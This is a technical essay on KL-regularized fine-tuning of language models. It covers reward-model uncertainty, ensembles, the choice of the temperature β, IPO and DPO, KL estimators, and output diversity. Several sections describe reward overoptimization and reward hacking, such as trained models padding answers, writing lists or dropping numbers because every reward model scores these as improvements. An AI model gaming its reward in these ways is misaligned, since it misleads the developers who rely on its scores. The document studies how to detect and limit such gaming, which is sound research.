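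Even a developer who had the whole distribution would not need to add the bonus. Hahami and colleagues present its optimistic sign as the Bayesian answer, given the exponential likelihood and no concern for robustness. But that sign comes from exact conditioning, which changes beliefs about the reward as well as the choice of response. The variational form would hold p fixed, like the coin's odds, so r would enter the objective only through its average, with no bonus.

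Some training methods could reintroduce the bonus. Suppose developers score each attempt with a reward model drawn at random from several, weight the attempt by exp(score/β) and train on the weighted attempts. Over many attempts, a response's average weight approaches the average of exp(score/β) across the reward models, which is the optimistic formula. Policy-gradient training with the same randomly drawn scores averages the scores themselves and adds no bonus.

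### Selecting upward errors

Fine-tuning can still overrate uncertain responses, but for a different reason. Each score is the true reward plus an error, and optimization favors high scores, including those that are high because their error is positive. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 0.88 too high on average. The reward model isn't biased towards any of the responses in advance, and the overestimate comes from selecting the highest score.

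This selection is gradual in the target distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) compares training on an imperfect reward model with training on the true reward. Compared with the target under the true reward, the target under the imperfect model multiplies each response's probability by exp(error/β), up to normalization. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in a response's favor multiplies its odds against an accurately scored response by 7.4.

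Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 under the reference model. The score then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the average score under the target rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, but the average true reward rises by only 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so half the gain in score comes from selecting errors. The true reward still improves in this example, but errors with heavier tails can do more damage.

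If the errors in the scores are Gaussian, the average of exp(score/β) over the possible errors is larger than exp(true reward/β) by exactly the factor that a variance bonus would give. So if a large family of responses has unreliable scores with independent errors, fine-tuning will give the family about as much total probability as the optimistic formula would.

Within the family, however, the two differ in which responses they favor. The bonus favors every uncertain response, even one whose score is accurate, while selection favors responses with positive errors and disfavors those with negative ones. Selection would therefore favor different responses under a second reward model with different errors. Averaging many independent reward models removes the selection effect because their errors cancel, but it would not remove a bonus for uncertainty that remains for lack of data.

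Experiments fit the selection account. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network five times on each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model chose the best of several responses, it scored its choice higher than the other models did, and models from a different pretraining run gave that choice much lower scores. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

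In principle, a properly calibrated average corrects for selection without any added bonus or penalty. In the Gaussian example, true quality and error have equal variance, so if a response scores 1 above the mean, the best estimate of its true reward is 0.5 above the mean. If every score had already been shrunk in this way, the true rewards of the selected responses would match their scores on average. Reward models aren't guaranteed to be calibrated like this, especially on the unfamiliar responses that optimization finds, and this is the practical argument for extra caution.

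### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is an adjustable weight.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. This let them measure reward overoptimization directly, by checking whether the large model's score fell while the small models' scores kept rising.

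The first test used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved final quality over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimization with either kind of label when using the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty, but there was some when using the plain mean with noisy labels.

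The second test used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it once Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and performance fell considerably.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases of the pessimistic effective reward. As β grows, the adversary changes the probabilities less and less, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst member, and the formula approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is the Gaussian case, with λ = 1/(2β).

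That last equation removes a setting developers would otherwise have to tune, but it may lead to too much caution. The λ of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues when picking the best response corresponds to a KL weight of β = 1. A KL weight of 0.01 would give a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalties on the policy and the adversary can have different weights, and that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for poorly calibrated uncertainty. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments that would settle the choice.

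The Gaussian formula can also go wrong when the ensemble members split into groups. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1, the exact pessimistic reward is −0.84, close to the lowest score, but the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, which is below every member's score. At β = 1, the exact value is 0.18 and the Gaussian value is 0.28. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because with five members even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and anything subtler can't be estimated well.

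### Shared errors

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, diversity in pretraining mattered most. When they picked the best summaries using reward models of the largest size they ensembled, a single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% over the model before alignment, an ensemble that shared one pretraining run achieved 87.3%, and an ensemble with five separate pretraining runs achieved 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A separate language model used as the judge also favored ensembles but found more overoptimization after reinforcement learning, so a judge trained on the same data can make the results look too good.

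Some faults survived in every ensemble:

- A model trained to be helpful began writing lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data matched the list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training with the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- A model trained to write good summaries made them twice as long and copied more from the source.
- A model trained to write factual summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

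In each case, every ensemble member scored the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be informative near the boundary between good and bad examples but understate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A variance penalty has little effect there because the variance is small.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the true reward earned by training on the mean of n such models approaches the true reward earned by training on the average of all the models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This limit is the ideal policy's performance if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the errors share a bias, adding models only brings the policy closer to the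 biased result.

Combining scores from different reward models can also go wrong, because comparisons don't determine each prompt's overall reward level. Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give scores that differ by a constant, which makes the minimum or variance of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

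### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a 2024 paper, proposes sharing one network among several final layers, each of which gives a score, and using the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, also from 2024, looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

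A Bayesian reward head puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into features h, and the reward is the weighted sum w·h. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S, the reward is also Gaussian, with mean m·h and variance hᵀSh. The variance is large when the features point in a direction that the training data barely covered. One pass through the network and one matrix multiplication give the mean and variance, and the Gaussian formula for the effective reward then applies exactly.

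All these methods save compute by sharing features, so if the network represents a padded answer and a thorough answer in the same way, no distribution over the final weights can separate them. The weaker results for ensembles whose members share a pretraining run suggest that this limitation matters in practice.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change how training uses the uncertainty. They focus on GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average. In their example, a concise, useful answer scores 8, while a padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. GRPO then slightly discourages the useful answer, with an advantage of −0.15, and strongly encourages the padded one, with an advantage of +1.66.

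Their reward model predicts a range for each reward, and a separate set of examples calibrates the width of that range. A wide range counts as noise. The method multiplies each response's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. This factor is near 1 for a confident score and near 0 for a guess. It works in both directions: an uncertain high score earns less encouragement and an uncertain low score less discouragement. In effect it is the shrinkage from the Gaussian example, so it corrects for selection without assuming that uncertain responses are bad.

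The reported experiments test only the reward model's predictions. They do not train a language model with the reweighted advantages, although the abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment. On HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings for the half of the responses that the reward model was most confident about. The best competing method explained 52.7%, and an ordinary model tested on a random half explained 35.7%.

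Similarly, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward hacking incidents by 93.6%, but this was in a simple grid world.

### When optimism is right

Researchers collecting preference data usually want the opposite sign, a bonus for uncertainty. In the earlier example, one response has a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its rival has a reward of exactly 1.0. The uncertain response has a 34% chance of being better. Trying it once lowers the reward by 0.2 on average. If the trial reveals its true reward, the developers can use the better response from then on, for an average reward of 1.115. That is 0.115 more per use than the rival gives, so two uses make up for the loss. If nobody checks the result, however, choosing the uncertain response loses 0.2 on average every time, and the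 developers learn nothing.

Optimism therefore suits online training, where people keep comparing new responses and the reward model keeps learning from the comparisons. If the model overrates a response, that response gets compared with others and its score is corrected. In offline training, the preference data is fixed, so such errors remain. Pessimism limits how far the policy can exploit them, but the policy also misses some good responses that the data doesn't cover.

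*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) handles both cases with one method. It fits the reward model to the preference data while also considering the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that a policy could reach under that reward model. It favors reward models with a higher attainable value online and a lower one offline. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, writes this as a single formula with a sign of +1 online and −1 offline. In a version based on DPO, the extra term pushes the policy away from a fixed comparison policy online and towards it offline. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of each response's uncertainty.

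*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces XPO, which adds an optimism term with weight α to an online form of DPO. In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, obtains a preference between them, and updates the policy. With α = 0, it is nearly the same as ordinary online DPO.

General optimism can still waste comparisons on responses that will never affect the policy. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) direct comparisons at the uncertain reward differences most relevant to improving the policy, which is closer to choosing comparisons whose results would change the decision.

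Results from Google DeepMind suggest that the savings can be large. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. They estimated the reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of it, and used the estimates to choose which response pairs to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched offline training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from online updating itself, and from a small positive constant in the training signal that kept performance from collapsing. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the comparisons, so the result shows faster learning of that model's preferences rather than people's.

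In this system, uncertainty affects which responses people (or a simulator) compare, but the policy still trains on a point estimate of the reward. Developers can therefore be optimistic when gathering data and cautious when training the model they will release.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that plain reward estimates are enough under KL regularization, both online and offline, without an optimistic or pessimistic adjustment. Online, the total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is because the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response that the reference model can produce above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). In their simulations, plain estimates did about as well as optimistic and pessimistic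 ones.

Plain averages failed badly in the example of the unknown action, but that is consistent with this result because the constants in Wu and colleagues' online regret bound include a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1 this factor is 2.7, and plain estimates are good enough. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, the same factor that caused soft Q-learning's wait of 198,000 rounds with ten actions. At β = 0.01 it has 44 digits, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

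## Sensitivity to the temperature

Wu and colleagues' factor of exp(1/β) assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the same rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the factor would be exp(10/β), so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards. Control researchers ran into this problem early and had to retune the temperature for every task. The problem arises even without chance events or uncertainty about the reward, so it applies in full to a language model that writes a single response.

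### Reward scale

The target distribution weights each response by exp(r/β), so only the ratio r/β matters, and multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. In the example with three responses, this would raise the probability of C at β = 1 from 37% to over 99.9%. Without a KL penalty, the scale wouldn't matter, because the policy with the highest average reward is the same in any units.

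As β grows without limit, r/β goes to zero for every response and the target becomes the reference model. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring response takes all the probability. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives this limit for image generators with a single best output. With right-or-wrong rewards, many responses tie for best, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the limit is then the reference model restricted to right answers. At exactly β = 0, this distribution is only one of many that maximize the objective, because every mixture of right answers scores 1.

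Between these limits, the average reward under the target rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the reward's variance. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.04 at β = 0.25. A small change in β therefore matters most while the target still includes both good and bad responses.

### The log-ratio formula

To compare two responses, divide one target probability by the other. The normalizing constant Z cancels:

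π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Taking logarithms gives

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The log odds between two responses under the target are their log odds under the reference model plus their reward gap divided by β. The formula does not depend on any other possible response.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how extreme the target can be at ordinary settings. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the log odds are 0.1/0.001 = 100, so the better response is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

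In their other example, the reference model favors the worse of two good responses. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. They are equally likely under the target when the reward gap divided by β equals the gap in log probability:

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

The target favors the more familiar response when β is above this value and the higher-reward response when β is below it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small policy at several temperatures and saw the preference switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. The formula gives odds for the higher-reward response of 0.8 to 1 at β = 0.15 and 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10, but about 10 billion to 1 at β = 0.01. Both responses keep a substantial probability only in a narrow range of β.

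Odds of 10⁴³ are less strange for long responses than for short ones. If two responses of 1,000 tokens differ by 0.1 in their average log probability per token, the reference model already makes one of them e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 in favor of the less likely response would only cancel that difference. The same β can therefore leave the reference model with almost no influence on one-word answers but a large influence on essays.

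### Temperature tuning in control

*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that the ratio of the temperature to the reward scale determines how much an agent explores.

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, maximizes reward plus the temperature times the policy's entropy. Its original version needed a suitable temperature for each task, and a poor choice could severely reduce performance. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that no constant temperature works well because the size of the rewards varies between tasks and changes during training as the policy improves and earns more.

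Their solution is to choose the entropy and let the algorithm find the temperature. The agent maximizes its average reward subject to a minimum average entropy, and the temperature becomes the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint, which is the penalty per unit of entropy below the minimum. The algorithm raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below the minimum and lowers it when the entropy is above. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the temperature about 10 times as high and leaves the policy unchanged.

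The entropy constraint applies to the average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues reject a fixed entropy for every state because an agent should act almost deterministically where one action is clearly best and explore where it isn't sure. In their simulated benchmarks, automatic tuning worked well in every environment and largely removed the need to tune the temperature by hand. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automatic tuning as usual in modern versions of the algorithm, although someone still has to choose the target entropy.

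K-learning lowers its temperature τ as the agent learns. It gives the agent an uncertainty bonus of σ²/(2τn), where n is the number of observations, and a reward of at most τ · log N for choosing randomly among N actions. The sum of the bonus and this upper bound is smallest at τ = σ/√(2n · log N), so the temperature should fall in proportion to 1/√n. This schedule follows from how quickly data reduces the agent's uncertainty. Fine-tuning on a fixed reward model has no such rule, because more training steps do not make the reward model more accurate.

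### Reward scales from preference data

Bradley-Terry reward gaps are log odds of preference, so they measure how consistently people prefer one response, which can differ from how much better that response is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer a correct medical explanation to a dangerous one that sounds plausible, the gap is only 0.4. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of the correct medical explanation by about 58 and the odds of the answer without a typo by about 10²⁰.

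Label noise also changes the scale of the reward. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did in some experiments, turns a 99% preference into 74.5% and shrinks the reward gap from 4.6 to 1.07, which has the same effect as raising β by a factor of 4.3. But a 60% preference becomes 55%, which only halves its gap. Since noise compresses large gaps more than small ones, no single change to β can undo it.

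Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that on the log-odds scale, a tiny increase in a preference probability close to 100% counts as much as a large increase around 50%. For example, going from 50% to 73% raises the log odds by about 1, and so does going from 99% to 99.6%.

The KL penalty fails completely when everyone prefers y₁ to y₂. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap, which remains infinite when divided by β, so the target gives y₂ a probability of zero however large β is.

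Small samples often make an uncertain preference look certain. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁. Three independent judgements will all favor it 51% of the time, and the preference will then look certain. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every pair in them looks certain.

DPO is more exposed to this problem than training with a separate reward model. Write h for the change in the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one:

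h = log[π(preferred) / π(rejected)] − log[π₀(preferred) / π₀(rejected)]

The DPO loss for one pair is −log[1 / (1 + exp(−βh))], which keeps falling as h rises, so no finite h minimizes it unless other comparisons push h down. In practice, a separate reward model can't output infinite reward gaps, and developers usually regularize it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting of the reward model keeps the final policy near the reference model. Training the reward model for longer can therefore act like lowering β, even if β itself is unchanged.

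### Identity preference optimization

The remedy proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself as the reward, without converting it to log odds. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. IPO maximizes

E[P(y preferred to y′)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the reward gap between two responses can't exceed 1, and training can't change their log odds by more than 1/β.

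Suppose two responses are equally likely under both π₀ and μ, and people always prefer the first. Against a response drawn from μ, the first ties with itself half the time and wins otherwise, so its reward is 0.75, and the second's is 0.25. The target gives the first response a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% at both values of β.

Like DPO, IPO can train directly on a list of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss for each pair is proportional to

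(h − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is smallest when h equals 1/(2β), so training has a finite target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation for why IPO stays closer to the reference model. In small experiments with three possible actions, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO put all its probability on an action that won every comparison, however strong the penalty was, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong.

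Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues didn't test IPO on language models, and later results suggest that a bounded reward isn't enough to preserve a model's abilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO models got significantly worse at common-sense completion and mathematics after training on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggests a possible reason. When the data compares only two of three responses, the loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but leaves the third undetermined, so a model could minimize the loss while giving nearly all the probability to the third response.

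Bounding the reward also removes some information. A response that wins 99.9% of comparisons scores only 0.009 higher than one that wins 99%, although it loses a tenth as often. If the losses are serious failures, the Bradley-Terry log odds, which differ by 2.3, may describe the difference better.

IPO papers define β differently, so developers can't copy a value from one to another without checking the definitions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a version of the loss in which the target for h is 1/β, twice the original target.

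### One β for many prompts

Rewards can vary much more for some prompts than for others. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target's divergence is σ²/(2β²). At β = 0.5, the model barely changes on a prompt with σ = 0.2, where the divergence is 0.08, but changes drastically on one with σ = 2, where the divergence is 8.

This allocation is right if a unit of reward is worth the same on every prompt, because the model changes most where changing increases reward the most. With preference data, though, a wide spread in rewards may only mean that people found those answers easy to compare.

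For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman gives exact formulas. If the reference model succeeds with probability A and the target with probability p, then

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[A/(1 − A)] + 1/β

Dymetman uses this to compare reference models of different strengths, but it applies equally to one model's success rates on different prompts. At β = 0.455, the penalty allows the odds of success to rise by a factor of 9:

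| Success rate of the reference model | Success rate of the target at β = 0.455 | β that gives a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.147 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.228 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.455 |
| 90% | 99% | infinite |

At β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so the target almost always succeeds in every row. Differences between prompts then come mainly from training, because a model that rarely produces a correct answer to a hard problem has little to learn from.

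### Current choices of β

Recent recipes for training on problems with checkable answers use a small β or drop the KL penalty. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, uses β = 0.001. With β = 0, the model had begun to repeat tokens at the end of its answers by step 1,200, while β = 0.01 kept it too close to the reference model. *TAROT* (2026), a method for training models to write code, uses β = 0.01 because that worked best on its main benchmarks, although 0.05 worked better on two others. In these two cases, changing β by a factor of five or ten affected the results.

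Dropping the KL penalty, as in the training of GLM-5, Kimi and TMax, avoids having to choose β, but the strength of the optimization still depends on other settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Those settings don't define a target distribution, so the log-ratio formula can't predict the model's final distribution.

Published values of β are hard to compare even when the rewards have the same range. If the code averages the penalty over 1,000 tokens but counts the reward once per response, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.0001.

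### Estimating the KL penalty

The formula used to estimate the KL penalty can change what β does. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common estimates. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimates are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both have the right average, because ρ averages 1 over the model's own tokens. K3 is often preferred because it varies less from sample to sample.

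An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each sampled response and which responses the model samples. Putting the estimate in the loss accounts only for the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever β is, and only adds noise.

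In training runs on mathematics problems with a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, K1 in the loss caused instability at several values of β. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable despite its biased gradient.

K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable option. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. The Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher. Lower values of β gave better results with either option, and training with no penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code.

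The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses generated by older copies of itself. With a β of only 0.005, both stable options prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty. So a small KL term can stabilize optimization even when it has little effect on the target.

These experiments used answer checkers, which make few mistakes, so they don't show that a small β is safe with a learned reward model. With a single learned reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of 0.2. The best temperature depends on how reliable the reward is as well as on its units.

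### KL targets

Developers can apply Haarnoja and colleagues' method to fine-tuning by choosing a maximum KL divergence and letting an algorithm find β. The problem becomes

maximize E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ δ

and β is the Lagrange multiplier. A simple controller raises β when the measured divergence is above δ and lowers it when the divergence is below. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the problem in this form, with a limit that grows in proportion to the length of the response.

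A KL target removes the dependence on reward scale. In the three-response example, the target distribution at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.34. If all the rewards became ten times larger, a controller set to a KL of 0.34 would settle at β = 10 and recover the same probabilities.

However, the controller raises the divergence to its target even when the reward provides no useful information. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and their scores differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. At β = 1 the model would hardly change. To reach a divergence of 0.34, the controller would lower β to about 0.012, and the model would learn to favor responses that happened to be scored too high.

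With right-or-wrong rewards, the limit can also be too loose to determine a single solution. Restricting the reference model to its right answers produces a divergence of −log A, where A is the fraction of its answers that are right. This is 0.69 if half are right. Any limit above −log A allows many policies that always succeed, and they all score the same on the objective. A limit on the average divergence over all prompts still produces a single β for the whole dataset, so it doesn't correct for differences in spread.

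### Per-prompt β and normalization

Setting β in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, or dividing the rewards by that standard deviation, would equalize the divergence across prompts, at least for normally distributed rewards. But both methods treat a prompt with meaningless differences between its answers like one with important differences. Haarnoja and colleagues found much the same fault in a fixed entropy for every state. Dividing all rewards by one number for the whole dataset is safer because it leaves the differences between prompts alone, and it also makes β easier to carry over from one reward model to another.

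GRPO's normalization is less predictable because it uses the current model's responses. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the reward by this standard deviation and leaving the penalty unchanged is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. The effective β is half the nominal value at a success rate of 50%, and about a tenth of it at 1% or 99%.

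Suppose the reference model succeeds half the time and β = 1. Without normalization, the target succeeds 73% of the time. With it, reward and penalty would balance where

log[p/(1 − p)] = 1/√(p(1 − p))

The right side is always larger, so the success rate keeps rising towards 100%. GRPO's own penalty grows faster near certainty, and for single-token answers the two sides balance at a success rate of 85%. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division rescales both, so β still sets the trade-off between them for each prompt.

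For tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman proposes choosing the target's success rate and calculating β from it. Developers would first estimate A, the reference model's success rate, by checking a batch of its answers. A success rate of 90% is easier to interpret than a β of 0.228, and the method could set a separate β for each prompt. However, the method doesn't determine which success rate is worth the loss of similarity to the reference model, and estimating A takes many samples on hard prompts. If A is 1%, a batch of 100 answers contains no right ones 37% of the time.

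### Changing β after training

It is also possible to change β without retraining. Let π₁ be the target at the training temperature β₁. The log-ratio formula gives the reward in terms of π₁ and π₀, so the target at another temperature β₂ is

π₂(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 − w) · π₁(y)^w, where w = β₁/β₂

This is the reference model when w = 0 and the trained model when w = 1. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty, and values above 1 to a weaker one. For the three responses, starting from the target at β = 1 and setting w = 4 gives response C a probability of 96%, the same as training at β = 0.25 would.

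The temperature β differs from the sampling temperature that users of language models can often adjust, which raises the model's own probabilities to a power and doesn't involve the reference model. Sampling from the β = 1 target at a sampling temperature of 0.5 squares its probabilities and gives C a probability of 41%. Halving β gives C 71%, because it squares the reward factor but not the reference model's probabilities.

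The mixing formula is exact for whole responses. In practice, a program would mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which is an approximation because it ignores how good the possible continuations are. The program would also have to run both models.

Training errors limit how large w can be, because w multiplies them. An error of 0.5 in the trained model's log odds becomes 2 at w = 4 and 0.25 at w = 0.5. Developers who want to compare several temperatures should therefore train at a fairly low β and mix the reference model back in. Training at an extremely low β is riskier, because recovering a response's probability at a higher β requires an accurate estimate of how unlikely training made it, and a model that almost never samples a response gets little training signal about it.

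## Loss of variety in the output

A model that gives the same answer every time is a poor source of story ideas, and extra attempts at a hard proof don't help if they all fail in the same way. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone destroys variety and that the KL penalty preserves it. The penalty preserves some variety, but less than they suggest, and much of the measured loss has other causes.

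### The case against the reinforcement learning frame

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution of texts, from a policy, which should choose the best action. Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives only that response, because any probability on another response lowers the average reward. They call this distribution collapse. The collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem as posed, so neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

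Adding the KL penalty makes the target distribution π* the solution, and training minimizes a divergence from π*. Korbak and colleagues argue that this divergence matters more than the reward maximization. They cite generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. GDC also trains a model to match a target distribution, but it averages over the target's responses instead of the model's own, so it is not equivalent to maximizing a reward. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC works about as well as KL-regularized fine-tuning.

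The argument is that minimizing divergence must explain the success of KL-regularized fine-tuning, because maximizing reward without it produces degenerate text, while minimizing divergence works well without maximizing reward. The KL-regularized objective can still be written as an average reward, but that reward depends on the model's current probabilities, and reinforcement learning gives no reason for choosing such a reward.

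The first premise is weaker when many responses tie for the highest reward, as they do when responses are scored only as right or wrong. Any mixture of right answers then gets the maximum reward, so the objective allows variety but doesn't require it.

### The penalty as an optimization aid

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a model often should converge on the single answer that looks best given the available information. The commenter saw the penalty as useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up, and argued that developers who want ten different samples should reward variety directly rather than keep the model close to web text. Another commenter noted that PPO already limits the size of each update, so with good tuning it may not need an explicit penalty.

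Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties, so training still amounts to updating a prior. He also denied that poor exploration was the problem, since the optimal policy is itself undesirable. The paper adds that a distribution is useful even when a user needs only one answer, because the spread of answers indicates how uncertain the model is, and a vote among many samples is often better than the single most probable output.

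These are good reasons to keep some variety, but they do not show that the reference model has the right amount or kind. A direct reward for variety could serve the same purposes.

### Correct answers with equal rewards

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse in a weak sense, which is that the target gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ would be enough.

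GX-Chen and colleagues prove a less reassuring result about correct answers. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the reward gap in the log-ratio formula is zero, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)

This holds at every β. Suppose the reference model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise:

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
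|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and right | 1 | 30% | 52.6% | 93.7% |
| Rare and right | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Wrong | 0 | 68% | 43.9% | 0.01% |

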